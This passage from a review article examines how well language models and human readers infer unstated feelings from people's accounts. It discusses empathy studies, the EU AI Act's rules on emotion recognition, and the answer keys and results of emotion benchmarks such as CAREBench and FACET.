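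Participants felt less heard when they believed that an AI had written the reply, which roughly cancelled out the advantage of the AI's replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that people in this experiment felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled. In the 2025 study's own comparison, outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, whatever the label. Those readers were judging replies to other people, so their ratings are weaker evidence about how it feels to receive one.

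*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between human and AI replies. In the first, 152 participants read 20 short descriptions of misfortunes, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died, and imagined themselves in each. They wrote three words for how they felt, picked a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", and received a reply that really came from that source. Across the studies, people chose human replies significantly more often, but the AI replies they did choose made them feel more heard and seemed to have taken more effort.

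Students and ChatGPT-4o had written the replies in advance, knowing the misfortune but not the participant's three words. A reply that suits the situation can evidently comfort someone even if its writer inferred nothing about that person in particular. This is easier for a father's death than for a sister's promotion, where a reply that suits one user could be badly wrong for another. The fourth study used participants' own experiences, which is closer to ordinary use.

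The ratings are also limited because participants rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, and those who often chose the AI may have viewed it more favourably. Earlier findings are more mixed. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite studies in which people found an AI's social behaviour unfulfilling or inappropriate.

These experiments support acknowledging what happened before giving advice. Their main gap for deciding how to answer the promotion message is that they varied who wrote the reply and how the researchers labelled it, but not whether it named a feeling. A direct test would give the same users a reply that names disappointment, one that asks how they feel and one that does neither. It would then compare how heard they felt after each reply with what they had been feeling.

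### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published Model Spec is its formal framework for model behaviour, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), aims for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and its general goals include preventing serious harm to users. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

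The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while also caring that the person has other sources of support. The constitution also says Claude should not express more confidence than it has. If Claude estimates a 0.62 probability that a user is disappointed, "You're disappointed" breaks that rule, but "I wonder if part of you was disappointed" does not.

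Principles this general largely leave it to the model whether to name a feeling, ask about it or say nothing. That is probably sensible, since the right choice depends on the user and the request, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular reply followed the principles.

### How the EU AI Act treats inferred emotions

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The European Commission (2026) repeats this definition in its July guidelines on transparency. Biometric data are personal data that a system derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or way of walking.

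The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system therefore excludes inference from the content of text alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that a system that infers emotions from written text does not use biometric data, but one that infers them from the way a person types does. A chatbot that reads the promotion message and guesses at disappointment is not an emotion recognition system under the Act. It would be one if it also inferred a feeling from how long the user hesitated before typing "my sister".

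The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not treat language-based AI companions as high-risk in themselves, but a companion may become high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A system that transcribes speech and uses only the words would seem to fall outside the definition of emotion recognition, while one that checks the voice for a tremor would not. A system can be high-risk even if only the user sees the result, as in the draft's example of a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from their heart rate.

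In workplaces and educational institutions, the Act bans systems that meet the definition, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not, for example, use a voice assistant to gauge how staff felt about a promotion decision. Elsewhere, these systems count as high-risk, and whoever deploys them must inform the people exposed to them by the time the exposure begins.

The distinction depends on the kind of data, not on how much they reveal. The Commission has expressed concern that such systems are intrusive and unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. These concerns also apply to text, since a user's account of what happened can reveal more about their feelings than their face does.

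The main change in 2026 was the postponement of the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, made this change and entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duty to inform people about emotion recognition was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. A companion app that infers feelings from users' voices must therefore tell them so now, although most of its other duties as a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027.

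Text-only systems must still comply with data protection law and with the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation. Their providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, that knowledge made people feel less heard, but a provider in the EU can't legally avoid this effect by letting users think a person wrote the reply.

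## Whose account of the feeling counts as the right answer

To score a system on the promotion message, a researcher needs to know what the user felt. Only the user has direct access to that feeling, so every test relies on a substitute that the researcher can record. Four substitutes are common, and they could lead to four different answers for this message.

| Standard | Possible answer for the promotion message | What a high score shows |
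|---|---|---|
| The user's self-report | Relieved | The system predicts how people who write such accounts describe their own feelings |
| The majority of observers | Disappointed | The system interprets the account as most readers do |
| The key of an expert, or of the person who wrote the test item | Envious | The system shares that person's judgement, or recovers what they intended |
| A label derived from theory | Frustrated (if the user could have influenced the result) | The system applies the theory's rule to the facts |

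A system that answers "disappointed" is right by one standard and wrong by the other three.

Observers can agree closely with one another and still be wrong about what someone feels. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) recounts a study of faces that the psychologist Paul Ekman described in 1972. American observers agreed on the emotions with an accuracy of .86, and Japanese observers with .79. These figures fell to .62 and .57 when the observers' answers were compared with what the people in the pictures had felt. Guessing would give .50.

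When observers judge text, their answers also depend on what researchers tell them to look for. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of texts with emotion ratings, gave crowd workers a list of linguistic hints for judging the writer's emotion. The hints made it easier to exclude careless workers, but they also directed attention to the wording, where an unstated feeling is least evident.

A majority vote hides how divided the readers were. If six out of ten readers choose disappointment and four choose relief, the answer key records only disappointment. A model can learn the winning label without learning about the split, the problem *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes.

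An answer key written by the item writer is reasonable for fictional characters because, as *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) points out, nobody can ask them what they feel. Expertise doesn't give annotators access to what a real person felt. For *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), trained annotators labelled the appraisals behind other people's accounts. They agreed poorly at first, so they discussed their differences face to face and refined the guidelines. Their final agreement, on the kappa scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from .31 for whether the event demanded attention to .89 for whether it was pleasant. Such training teaches annotators to apply the same rules, which raises agreement whether or not the rules match what the writers felt.

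Labels derived from theory are the least reliable answer key for a real user's feelings. Even for the simple stories used by Gandhi and colleagues, participants often disagreed with the theory's label. Troiano and colleagues used a classifier to predict people's emotions from their own ratings of 21 appraisals. It reached an F1 score of .35, compared with about .08 for guessing. That is reasonably good evidence for appraisal theory, but an answer key with that much error would mark many correct answers wrong.

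### How well readers match writers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, directly measured how much self-report labels differ from observer labels. They asked social media users in the United States to provide screenshots of their recent posts and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". This produced 729 usable posts from 123 users.

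Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and compared the result with the author's labels.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision (share of their labels that matched the author's) | Recall (share of the author's labels that they found) | Average F1 |
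|---|---|---|---|
| Similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

After a correction for chance, agreement with the writers ranged from none (a kappa of 0) to fair (0.45), depending on the emotion. Relief was among the hardest emotions for both people and models to identify.

The models did better than people because they found more of the authors' emotions, though the labels they assigned were no more likely to be right. They also assigned emotions more readily than the authors did. The models' majority vote called 0.1% of posts neutral, while the authors called 6.3% neutral. Random extra labels would have had much lower precision, so the models weren't merely guessing. But majority voting may also have put people at a disadvantage, because if three readers choose "joy", "excitement" and "optimism" for the same post, no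 label gets a majority.

Near-synonyms explain some of the mismatch. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, the average F1 rose to 0.47 for similar readers, 0.45 for dissimilar readers and 0.54 for the models. These scores are still low, even though any test gets easier with fewer categories. Some posts also contain too little information for anyone to infer the feelings behind them. One writer introduced a new pet dove in two short sentences with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

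The study is less direct evidence about unstated feelings in text than it may seem, because 56% of the posts included images. The writers also labelled the emotions that their posts *expressed*, which may leave out feelings they had but kept to themselves. Someone who posted a cheerful photograph of the dinner with their sister could truthfully tick "joy" and "pride" and leave out the disappointment. The gap between writers and readers could well be larger for feelings that people don't express.

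The researchers also checked the authors' labels and could not justify 9.2% of them from the posts. They rightly kept these labels, because a label can be true of the author even if nothing in the post supports it. Deleting them would have made the readers look more accurate by removing the cases in which the text misled them.

### Tests built on the writer's own words

For crowd-enVENT, Troiano and colleagues paid 2,379 people to describe events from their own lives. Each writer received one of 12 emotions, or "no particular emotion", and completed a sentence such as "I felt anger when…". The collection has 6,600 descriptions averaging about 20 words. The researchers then replaced the emotion words in 1,200 of them with dots, and five readers tried to work out how each writer had felt.

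A reader's label matched the writer's 50% of the time and another reader's 52% of the time. So, unlike Ekman's observers, the readers agreed with one another hardly more often than with the writers. The five readers' combined votes had an F1 score of .56, while a classifier trained on 4,860 other descriptions scored .59. The classifier's biggest advantages were on trust and on events that caused no emotion, perhaps because it had learned what people tend to write when asked to describe these.

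The readers' most striking weakness was in recognising that a writer had felt nothing. Their majority vote found only 21% of those cases. One writer reported no emotion about breaking up with a partner, and all five readers chose sadness. (Some writers may have picked such events because their own calm had surprised them.)

Another writer had organized a funeral service for an aunt and felt proud of it. Again, all five readers chose sadness. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) attributes the difference to appraisals. People who interpret the event as sad assume that the writer had little control, while pride goes with being in control. A sixth reader would probably have chosen sadness too, but asking the writer could have settled the question.

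Crowd-enVENT's writers started from an emotion and looked for an event to fit it. EXPRESS, the benchmark that Shu, Joshi and colleagues introduced in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2026), avoids this by using 33,679 Reddit posts, averaging 259 words, that people wrote for their own reasons. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I feel" and "I am" followed by an emotion word, removed that word, and had 14 language models fill it in. The missing words cover 251 emotions.

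The researchers scored the answers in three ways. The strictest score counts only the exact word as correct. For the other two, they described each word by ten yes-or-no values, eight for basic emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment, based on crowd workers' associations. One score requires all ten values to match, so "furious" counts as correct for "angry". The other is an F1 score that gives partial credit.

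| GPT-4o, the best model tested | Exact word | All ten values | Partial credit (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 31.3% | 38.8% | .711 |
| With four similar posts as examples | 36.4% | 43.6% | .738 |

Random values would get .322 on the last score. The same answers look poor or fairly good depending on the scoring rule. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the differences between the scores are more informative than their level. The models also tended to use words such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where people more often wrote "scared", "sad" or "tired".

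Like any test of this kind, EXPRESS is limited because its missing words are feelings that the writers did state, and people may state different feelings from those they leave unstated. The rest of a post can also give the answer away. For example, one writer with a new film role reports being "scared" that the director will discover their lack of acting experience, and the missing word is "afraid".

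Shu and colleagues also compared self-report with expert judgement. They took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different values, and showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They rated the two words equal for five posts and reached no majority for the other 22. If the experts' choices had been used as the right answers, the model's word would have replaced the writer's in those 97 cases. The experts were only judging which word fitted the text better, and all three agreed on just 36.2% of the posts. Even so, experts can evidently find an answer convincing when it differs from the writer's own.

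### Describing a feeling during a conversation

For *Emotion Transcription in Conversation*, Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues (2026) collected 1,002 written dialogues in Japanese from 199 crowd workers. As in EmpatheticDialogues, a speaker told a listener about an experience that matched one of 32 emotion words. Immediately after each message, its writer described what they were feeling or intending at that moment, using their own words instead of choosing from a list of emotions. Each dialogue had ten messages, which gave 10,020 descriptions.

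Models then had to write the description themselves from the conversation so far. To score them, another language model split each description into separate claims. For example, "angry that my feelings are not understood, but also sad" contains two. Precision is the share of the tested model's claims that the person's description supports, and recall is the share of the person's claims that the tested model's description supports.

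The best F1 score was 14.29%, from a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on other dialogues in the collection. GPT-4.1 scored 13.99% with no examples. It made 3.39 claims per description, while people made 1.35 about themselves. It therefore covered more of what people reported (42.27% recall), but most of its claims had no support in those reports (14.73% precision). These scores can understate how often the models named the right emotion, because a claim gets no credit if it also includes a reason that the person left out.

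In one dialogue, GPT-4.1 identified the speaker's feelings at the wrong time. The speaker recounted how a cyclist without lights shot out in front of their car at night, leaving them terrified, then relieved, and later angry. GPT-4.1 reported these three feelings, but the test asked how the speaker felt during the conversation. The speaker described themselves as happy because the listener had understood. Of the models compared, only the trained one mentioned happiness.

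The promotion message has the same ambiguity. The user may have been miserable when they heard the news and cheerful by the time they wrote. An inference of disappointment would then be right about the first moment and wrong about the second, so both the test and the system need to specify which moment the inference refers to.

People may also feel and write differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants wrote to what they believed was a customer service chatbot, but a person was secretly typing the replies. The participants then labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from outside annotators' labels, and the two sets agreed most on neutral messages, gratitude and anger. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) pairs labels from observers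 with labels from the people who lived through the events, using longer accounts. The observers tended to assign fewer emotions.

### How self-report can go wrong

Self-report is the most useful of the four standards for a dialogue system because it comes from the person who reads the reply. Like any measurement, it has errors.

Crowd-enVENT's writers could choose an event from any time in their lives, so their accounts depended on memory. Their average confidence in their memories was above 4.4 out of 5, but people can be confident about a memory that has changed. The researchers could not verify that the events had happened. They also worried that questions such as "Was it sudden?" would lead people to theorise in retrospect about their own behaviour, so they asked writers to rate statements instead.

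Social pressure can affect which feelings users report. A user who believes a good sibling should be glad may report gladness, especially if other people could see the answer. Payment can have a similar effect. A crowd worker who has agreed to describe a moment of pride has a reason to say they felt proud.

People who choose from a fixed list of emotions can report only the feelings on it. Crowd-enVENT's list includes neither envy nor disappointment, so the writer of the promotion message could not have reported either. The list that Li and colleagues used has disappointment but not envy. Free text removes this limit, but observers then have to interpret the self-report. When three annotators sorted the Japanese speakers' own descriptions into seven categories, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of .533), and for disgust the kappa was .233.

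**Mixed feelings.** In the study by Li and colleagues, people labelling their own posts chose two or more emotions for 62% of the posts they didn't call neutral. In the Japanese dialogues, only 5.6% of the emotional descriptions received two or more. Much of this difference probably comes from the method. The people in Li's study could tick near-synonyms from a long list, whereas the annotators of the Japanese descriptions had seven broad categories, and each label needed a majority.

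**Alexithymia** is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. It varies in degree, and psychologists usually treat it as a personality trait, not an illness. A user with marked alexithymia might notice a tight stomach and poor sleep since the promotion, yet be unable to tell whether they are disappointed, angry or anxious. If they answer "I'm fine", they may be sincere, but the answer is weak evidence of what they feel. Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire in which people rate their own ability to identify and describe feelings, so the measure also relies on self-report. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on neurotypical ways of expressing emotion.

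### Could a system be right when the user disagrees?

If the user says, "I'm not disappointed", a system that has seen two sentences about their life has very little basis for insisting that they are. It has a somewhat stronger claim to being right about a past feeling. Suppose the user says after the dinner that they felt only pride, and a month later says, "I was hurt, actually. I just didn't want to admit it." By that later account, a system that had inferred hurt from the original message would have been right while the user was still reporting only pride.

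To test for this, researchers could have the system record its inference without showing it to the user. They would ask the user about the feeling at the time and again a month later. The inference must stay hidden because hearing "You seem hurt" might lead the user to agree later.

In an invented example of this result, 100 users say they aren't disappointed, and the system privately infers disappointment in 30 of them. A month later, nine of those 30 say they were disappointed after all, compared with seven of the other 70. That is 30% against 10%, so the inference contained information that the first reports lacked. But if the system had contradicted all 30 users, it would have contradicted 21 who never changed their minds, so an inference that is informative across many people can still be a poor reason to overrule any one of them.

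Even a changed report wouldn't be conclusive. If the sister became insufferable in her new job, the user might remember the dinner more bitterly than they had experienced it. Constructionists could add that finding the word "hurt" partly creates the feeling, in which case the later report didn't reveal a feeling that was already there. Heart rate data wouldn't settle the question either, since a racing heart fits fear, anger and excitement. The best evidence would be several reports over time, together with behaviour that the user had no reason to stage, such as avoiding the sister's calls. Crowd-enVENT, EXPRESS and the Japanese dialogues have only one self-report for each feeling, so they can't show whether a system ever identifies a feeling more accurately than the user does.

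### Disagreement across cultures and languages

A reader and a writer can disagree without either having made a mistake. Readers from different cultures or families may infer different feelings from the promotion message, such as pride or envy, and each reader could be right about most people they know. A majority vote favours the background most common among the readers, and a system that learns from the vote will apply that background's assumptions to everyone.

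Background has had only small measured effects so far. In the study by Li and colleagues, individual readers who resembled the author had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for those who did not. Giving the models the author's age group, gender and race hardly changed their scores. In crowd-enVENT, sharing an ethnicity or a level of education made no substantial difference to agreement, but women agreed with one another more than men did (F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.45), mainly about what causes guilt and shame.

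These results are at best weak evidence that culture matters little. The study by Li and colleagues used posts only from people who lived in the United States, and age, gender and race are rough substitutes for culture. Crowd-enVENT accepted only native speakers of English from six countries. Neither study could have detected even a large difference between, for example, Japanese and American readers of the same message.

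Language adds a difficulty even when users report their own feelings. Tanaka and colleagues used Japanese translations of the 32 English emotion words from EmpatheticDialogues. This assumes that both languages divide feelings in the same places. Speakers also described their feelings in their own words, but annotators later labelled those descriptions with seven categories from Ekman's work. A fairer test would collect the self-report in the language in which the person told the story and recruit observers from the same community. It would also keep the observers' disagreements in the answer key, so that a system could get credit for recognising that a message has more than one reasonable interpretation.

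## What tests of current models measure and find

CAREBench, in which Sun and colleagues paired writers' labels with observers' labels, is the most informative recent test of whether models can infer feelings from an account. It covers the steps between the event and the feeling as well as the final answer, so researchers can see where an inference goes wrong.

### From a story to its writer's feelings

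The researchers collected 1,000 stories about recent events from people in the United Kingdom and the United States. A chatbot asked each writer what had happened, what they had wanted, how it had left them feeling and what else had mattered to them. It joined the answers into a story of about 95 words, with as little rewording as possible. The writer then answered five open questions about how they had appraised the event, such as "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?", and rated 22 statements, such as "I saw this situation coming." Finally, they chose every emotion they had felt from ten groups of positive emotions and ten of negative ones.

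For 500 of the stories, five other people and six models read the story and went through the same steps to predict the writer's answers. If a model wrongly infers anger from the promotion message, its earlier answers might show that it inferred that the user blamed the hiring panel, or that it inferred no blame and still answered "anger".

The table gives F1 scores for a typical observer and the two strongest models, measured against the writers' own labels. A per-story score is the average of the scores for each story, while a pooled score is calculated from the labels for all the stories together.

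| | Negative, per story | Negative, pooled | Positive, per story | Positive, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 0.564 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.525 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.621 | 0.490 | 0.535 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.556 | 0.517 |

Both models inferred negative emotions better than the observers did. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are worse at positive emotions, but that depends on the scoring method. Claude scores well below the observers when each story is scored separately, and slightly above them when the labels are pooled. The two results probably differ because 544 of the 1,000 writers reported no positive emotion. If a model adds one positive emotion to such a story, its score for that story drops to zero, but the pooled score counts only one error among thousands of labels. The per-story score seems more relevant to a dialogue system, because a user who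 felt nothing positive isn't helped by the system's accuracy with other people.

Claude chose the group "sympathy, concern, compassion" almost three times as often as the writers did, and was right in about a fifth of those cases. The observers were right about equally often but chose it much less. Models can also choose a label too rarely. GPT-5.2 found only 32% of the cases in which writers felt hopeful, while the observers found 60%. A writer can easily leave hope out of a story about a setback, such as losing a promotion, and may well still feel it.

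CAREBench doesn't test only unstated feelings, however, because the chatbot asked the writers how they felt. All five stories that the paper prints in full include the answer. A basketball fan whose team lost felt "upset and frustrated", and a parent whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". The models still had to infer the other emotions, since writers who reported negative emotions chose 3.4 emotion groups on average. Separate scores for stated and unstated emotions would be more useful, and the published data should make them possible.

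Among the appraisals, the models had the most difficulty judging accountability, control and certainty, and the least judging whether the event mattered to the writer. This is a problem for interpreting the promotion message, because the job fairly obviously mattered to the user, but it isn't obvious whom they hold responsible.

Two evaluators also compared appraisals by Claude and by the observers with the writers' own for 100 stories. They judged 57% of Claude's answers and 45% of the observers' consistent with the writer's. In one story, a friend's 96-year-old mother has died after a long illness, and the writer said the event "didn't really help or hurt me". The observer wrote that it had hurt the writer. Claude wrote that the writer was used to loss and had not been hurt. The evaluators often disagreed (a kappa of 0.25), so the evidence for Claude's overall advantage is tentative.

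### Whether the models use the appraisals

A model could score well by associating lost games with frustration. To test for this, Sun and colleagues looked for appraisals that a writer and an observer had rated in opposite ways. They gave the model the story with the writer's explanation, then the same story with the observer's, and checked whether the model's answers moved in the same direction as the people's ratings.

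The answers from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-9B changed as expected on most appraisals. Those from Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, changed less, although both models had scored higher than the observers on negative emotions. So a good emotion score doesn't show that a model used the writer's appraisal to infer the emotion. This matters most for users with unusual reactions, such as relief at losing a promotion.

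The researchers also tested whether four open models could predict which appraisals people would disagree about. They ran each model repeatedly on the same story and compared the spread of its ratings with the spread among the five observers. Qwen correctly identified the most disputed of the 22 appraisals 5.4% of the time, barely better than guessing (4.5%). Giving it the observers' ages, backgrounds and personality scores raised this only to 7.8%. A system with this weakness couldn't identify when to ask for clarification, because it couldn't distinguish a message that most people interpret alike from one they interpret differently.

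### Why a model's own reasoning can make it worse

The writers' explanations of their appraisals helped every model predict the writers' ratings. When the models used their own explanations, most became less accurate, and all six did worse on negative emotions. GPT-5.2's per-story F1 score fell from 0.63 to about 0.53, below the observers' score. Claude's fell by about 0.06.

A writer's explanation can include facts that the story omits, while a model's explanation contains only what is in the story and the model's guesses about it. In one story, a couple finally get a promising diagnosis for the wife's pain after six years. The husband explained that things had gone "pretty much as expected" because he had been optimistic, which nobody could have learned from the story.

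The guesses did harm because the model received them as part of the writer's account. Sun and colleagues also noticed that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate. For example, the basketball fan said he had not felt in control because he was "just watching the game from home", but Claude, writing as the fan, said the loss "made me feel completely powerless and frustrated".

Suppose, to use invented labels, that the fan chose "angry" and "sad", and that the model first chooses the same two. Its F1 score is 1. After reading that the fan felt completely powerless, the model adds "despair" and "panicked". It still finds both of the fan's emotions, but only half of its labels are right:

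F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with the gains from step-by-step reasoning that Gandhi and colleagues found. Their stories stated the appraisals, so a model had little to infer, and it had to pick one of four emotions, so reasoning couldn't lead it to add more. In CAREBench, a model has to infer the appraisals, can choose any number of emotions, and must match one person instead of a majority.

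Results from Kotaprolu and colleagues fit this explanation. Their scenes don't state the appraisals either, and step-by-step prompting didn't improve performance overall. The average F1 score across seven models was 46.1 out of 100 with it and 47.3 without it.

CAREBench switched off the models' built-in thinking modes, because a pilot study had found no significant benefit, and supplied the explanations as separate pieces of text of about 60 tokens each. A model that reasons freely can reject its first guess, but here the guess was already in the story, so the results don't show that reasoning before an answer is harmful in general. The narrower lesson is that developers shouldn't feed a model's guesses about a user back to it as facts. One answer from the user is probably more useful than another paragraph of the model's speculation.

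### Hidden emotions

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models from 2025 on FACET, a test of 480 items, each in English and Chinese. In 60 of the items, a speaker expresses an emotion fairly openly, and in another 60, the speaker hides it behind sarcasm, politeness or passive aggression. For both kinds, the model chooses from a list of 62 emotions.

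| | Apparent emotion, English | Hidden emotion, English | Apparent emotion, Chinese | Hidden emotion, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 67% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 67% | 48% |

With 60 items of each kind, GPT-5's 28-point gap in English is too large to be due to chance in which items the researchers included, but its 9-point gap in Chinese could be. All nine models did worse on hidden emotions in both languages, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the models all answered the same items, so an odd answer key would have lowered all their scores.

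In one hidden-emotion item, Mary discovers that her husband has been secretly deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was only clearing his phone's memory. Mary replies that he and the ex are chatting very happily, and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" Her question is literally an offer to keep out of the way, but someone who has just caught her husband in a lie is unlikely to mean that, so a reader infers that she is being sarcastic and therefore angry.

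The item's official answer is "Dissatisfaction / Anger", but the options also include jealousy, disappointment, humiliation, resentment and grievance, and Mary could easily feel any of them. A model that chose jealousy would get no credit, because the answer key records only what the experts agreed on.

Another problem with the English version is that Mary's question sounds unnatural, which obscures the sarcasm. Lv and colleagues also chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, and English speakers may not distinguish "aversion", "disgust" and "dissatisfaction" in the same way. They translated the items back to check that the meaning was preserved, but that doesn't ensure that the English sounds natural. Some of the fall from 58% to 32% may therefore reflect the translation.

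In another item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without giving reasons. The junior colleague answers, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues think the models mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. If so, the mistake matters because someone who is pushing back may find comfort patronising. But the junior colleague could be both hurt and defiant.

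An answer key that kept readers' disagreements could give "grievance" partial credit. The researchers compared the models with an expert key and with one another, but they would also need a human score on the same items to judge whether 32% is poor. Guessing a single label would score under 2%, and people might not do very well either.

FACET also has 60 case descriptions in which the model rates the severity of a psychological crisis on five levels. The scores varied more between models than on the other reasoning tasks, from 34% for GLM-4.5 to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese. When a description contained contradictory signs, most models overestimated the severity. Several gave a raised rating to someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. The scale may have contributed to this error, because its lowest level is already passive suicidal thinking and it has no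 level for a person who is merely fed up. (Tests built specifically for crises cover this ability in more depth.)

### Good at recognition, poor in conversation

In the rest of FACET, models reply to a user, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges pairs of replies with the model names hidden. Each win raises a model's Elo-style rating, and beating a stronger opponent raises it more. In Chinese, GPT-5 had the second-best average on the recognition and reasoning tasks (63%) but the lowest conversation rating (825). Kimi K2 scored 52% on those tasks but had the second-highest conversation rating (1,214). In English, Kimi K2 ranked first for conversation.

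Lv and colleagues use one case to show how models differ in capturing unspoken feelings. A user describes taking a day off to prepare a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao, a Chinese model, asked whether forcing a smile through dinner had felt "like something was stuck in your chest", and pointed out that her husband had remembered someone else's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed options for talking to her husband.

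But the user does state her main feeling, writing that inside she was "deeply hurt", so GPT-5 could have recognised the hurt and still written the same reply. Doubao's reply focused on the hurt and GPT-5's offered solutions. The replies differ more in how the models chose to respond and what wording they used than in what they inferred.

The judge's instructions gave that difference a lot of weight. For this task, the judge had to favour personal acknowledgement over stock phrases and penalise English replies of more than 300 words. GPT-5 did much better when the judge looked for useful ways of coping, ranking second of the nine models in English. Its replies therefore offered good practical help in a stiff, formulaic manner, despite their low overall rating. A user who wanted a plan for talking to her husband might reasonably have preferred GPT-5's reply.

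The judge also had no way to check whether Doubao's image was accurate, because the user never mentioned her chest. If she had felt cold anger instead, the vivid line would have been wrong but might still have won.

Gemini was both a judge and one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it finished third in Chinese and seventh in English. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of three psychologists (an overall kappa of 0.64), which supports using it in place of expert readers. However, neither Gemini nor the psychologists were the people whose feelings were being inferred.

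Lv and colleagues suspect that preference training teaches models empathetic phrases without the reasoning behind them. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested models before and after that training, so this remains a guess. The same gap appears in AttuneBench, a test based on longer conversations in which models interpret the conversation and draft a reply at every turn. Its paper, *Evaluating Emotional Intelligence in LLMs*, reports that Qwen was the strongest model on measures of the whole conversation, but its own replies scored nine points below those of the next-lowest model.

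### What three other tests add

Most tests describe an event and ask the model to infer a feeling. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, also tested the reverse, using games like "Split or Steal". When told only that a player was angry, disappointed or regretful, the models usually inferred that the player had cooperated and the other had not. They rarely inferred that both had betrayed each other, though that outcome is just as bad for the player. This seems sensible for anger, because someone who kept a promise has more cause for anger than someone who broke one. It makes less sense for regret, which a player could easily feel about their own betrayal.

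When inferring an emotion from a story, the four models chose the one that theory predicted from a list of six 52% to 58% of the time. Some models, notably Gemma 7B, gave high ratings for anger whenever a story mentioned unfairness, regardless of the outcome. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut.

*Do Machines Think Emotionally?* suggests that the link between anger and unfairness is widespread among models. Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to appraise 308 situations as if the events had happened to the models themselves. In every model, unfairness predicted anger better than unpleasantness did. The method shows which appraisals a model associates with each emotion, but it does not require the model to guess who another person is, which is most of the difficulty in conversation. A model could therefore have an excellent general concept of envy and still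 misjudge whether a particular user envies their sister.

In EmoScene, the collection by Kotaprolu and colleagues, trust was the most common label and the one that the models missed most often. People can show this feeling through how they treat one another. In one scene, Keisha soothes a stranger's crying baby and offers to hold it while the mother rests. Her label is trust, but a model described her as caring and wrote that there was "no direct indication that Keisha feels trust".

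The researchers conclude that models recognise trust only when the text names it. In this scene, however, the model's answer is defensible. The mother shows trust by handing over her baby, and Keisha's behaviour looks more like kindness. The three annotators agreed less about trust than about any other emotion (a kappa of 0.27), so many of the apparent misses may be reasonable answers.

In another scene, which resembles the promotion message, Sonia sees a post about Frank's trip to Bali, feels her stomach unsettle, and compares her routine life with his glamorous one. Most readers would probably say that she is envious. EmoScene's eight emotions don't include envy, so no model could have given the best answer. The answer key lists sadness and anticipation, and a model that added anger was marked wrong.

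### Faults that tests share

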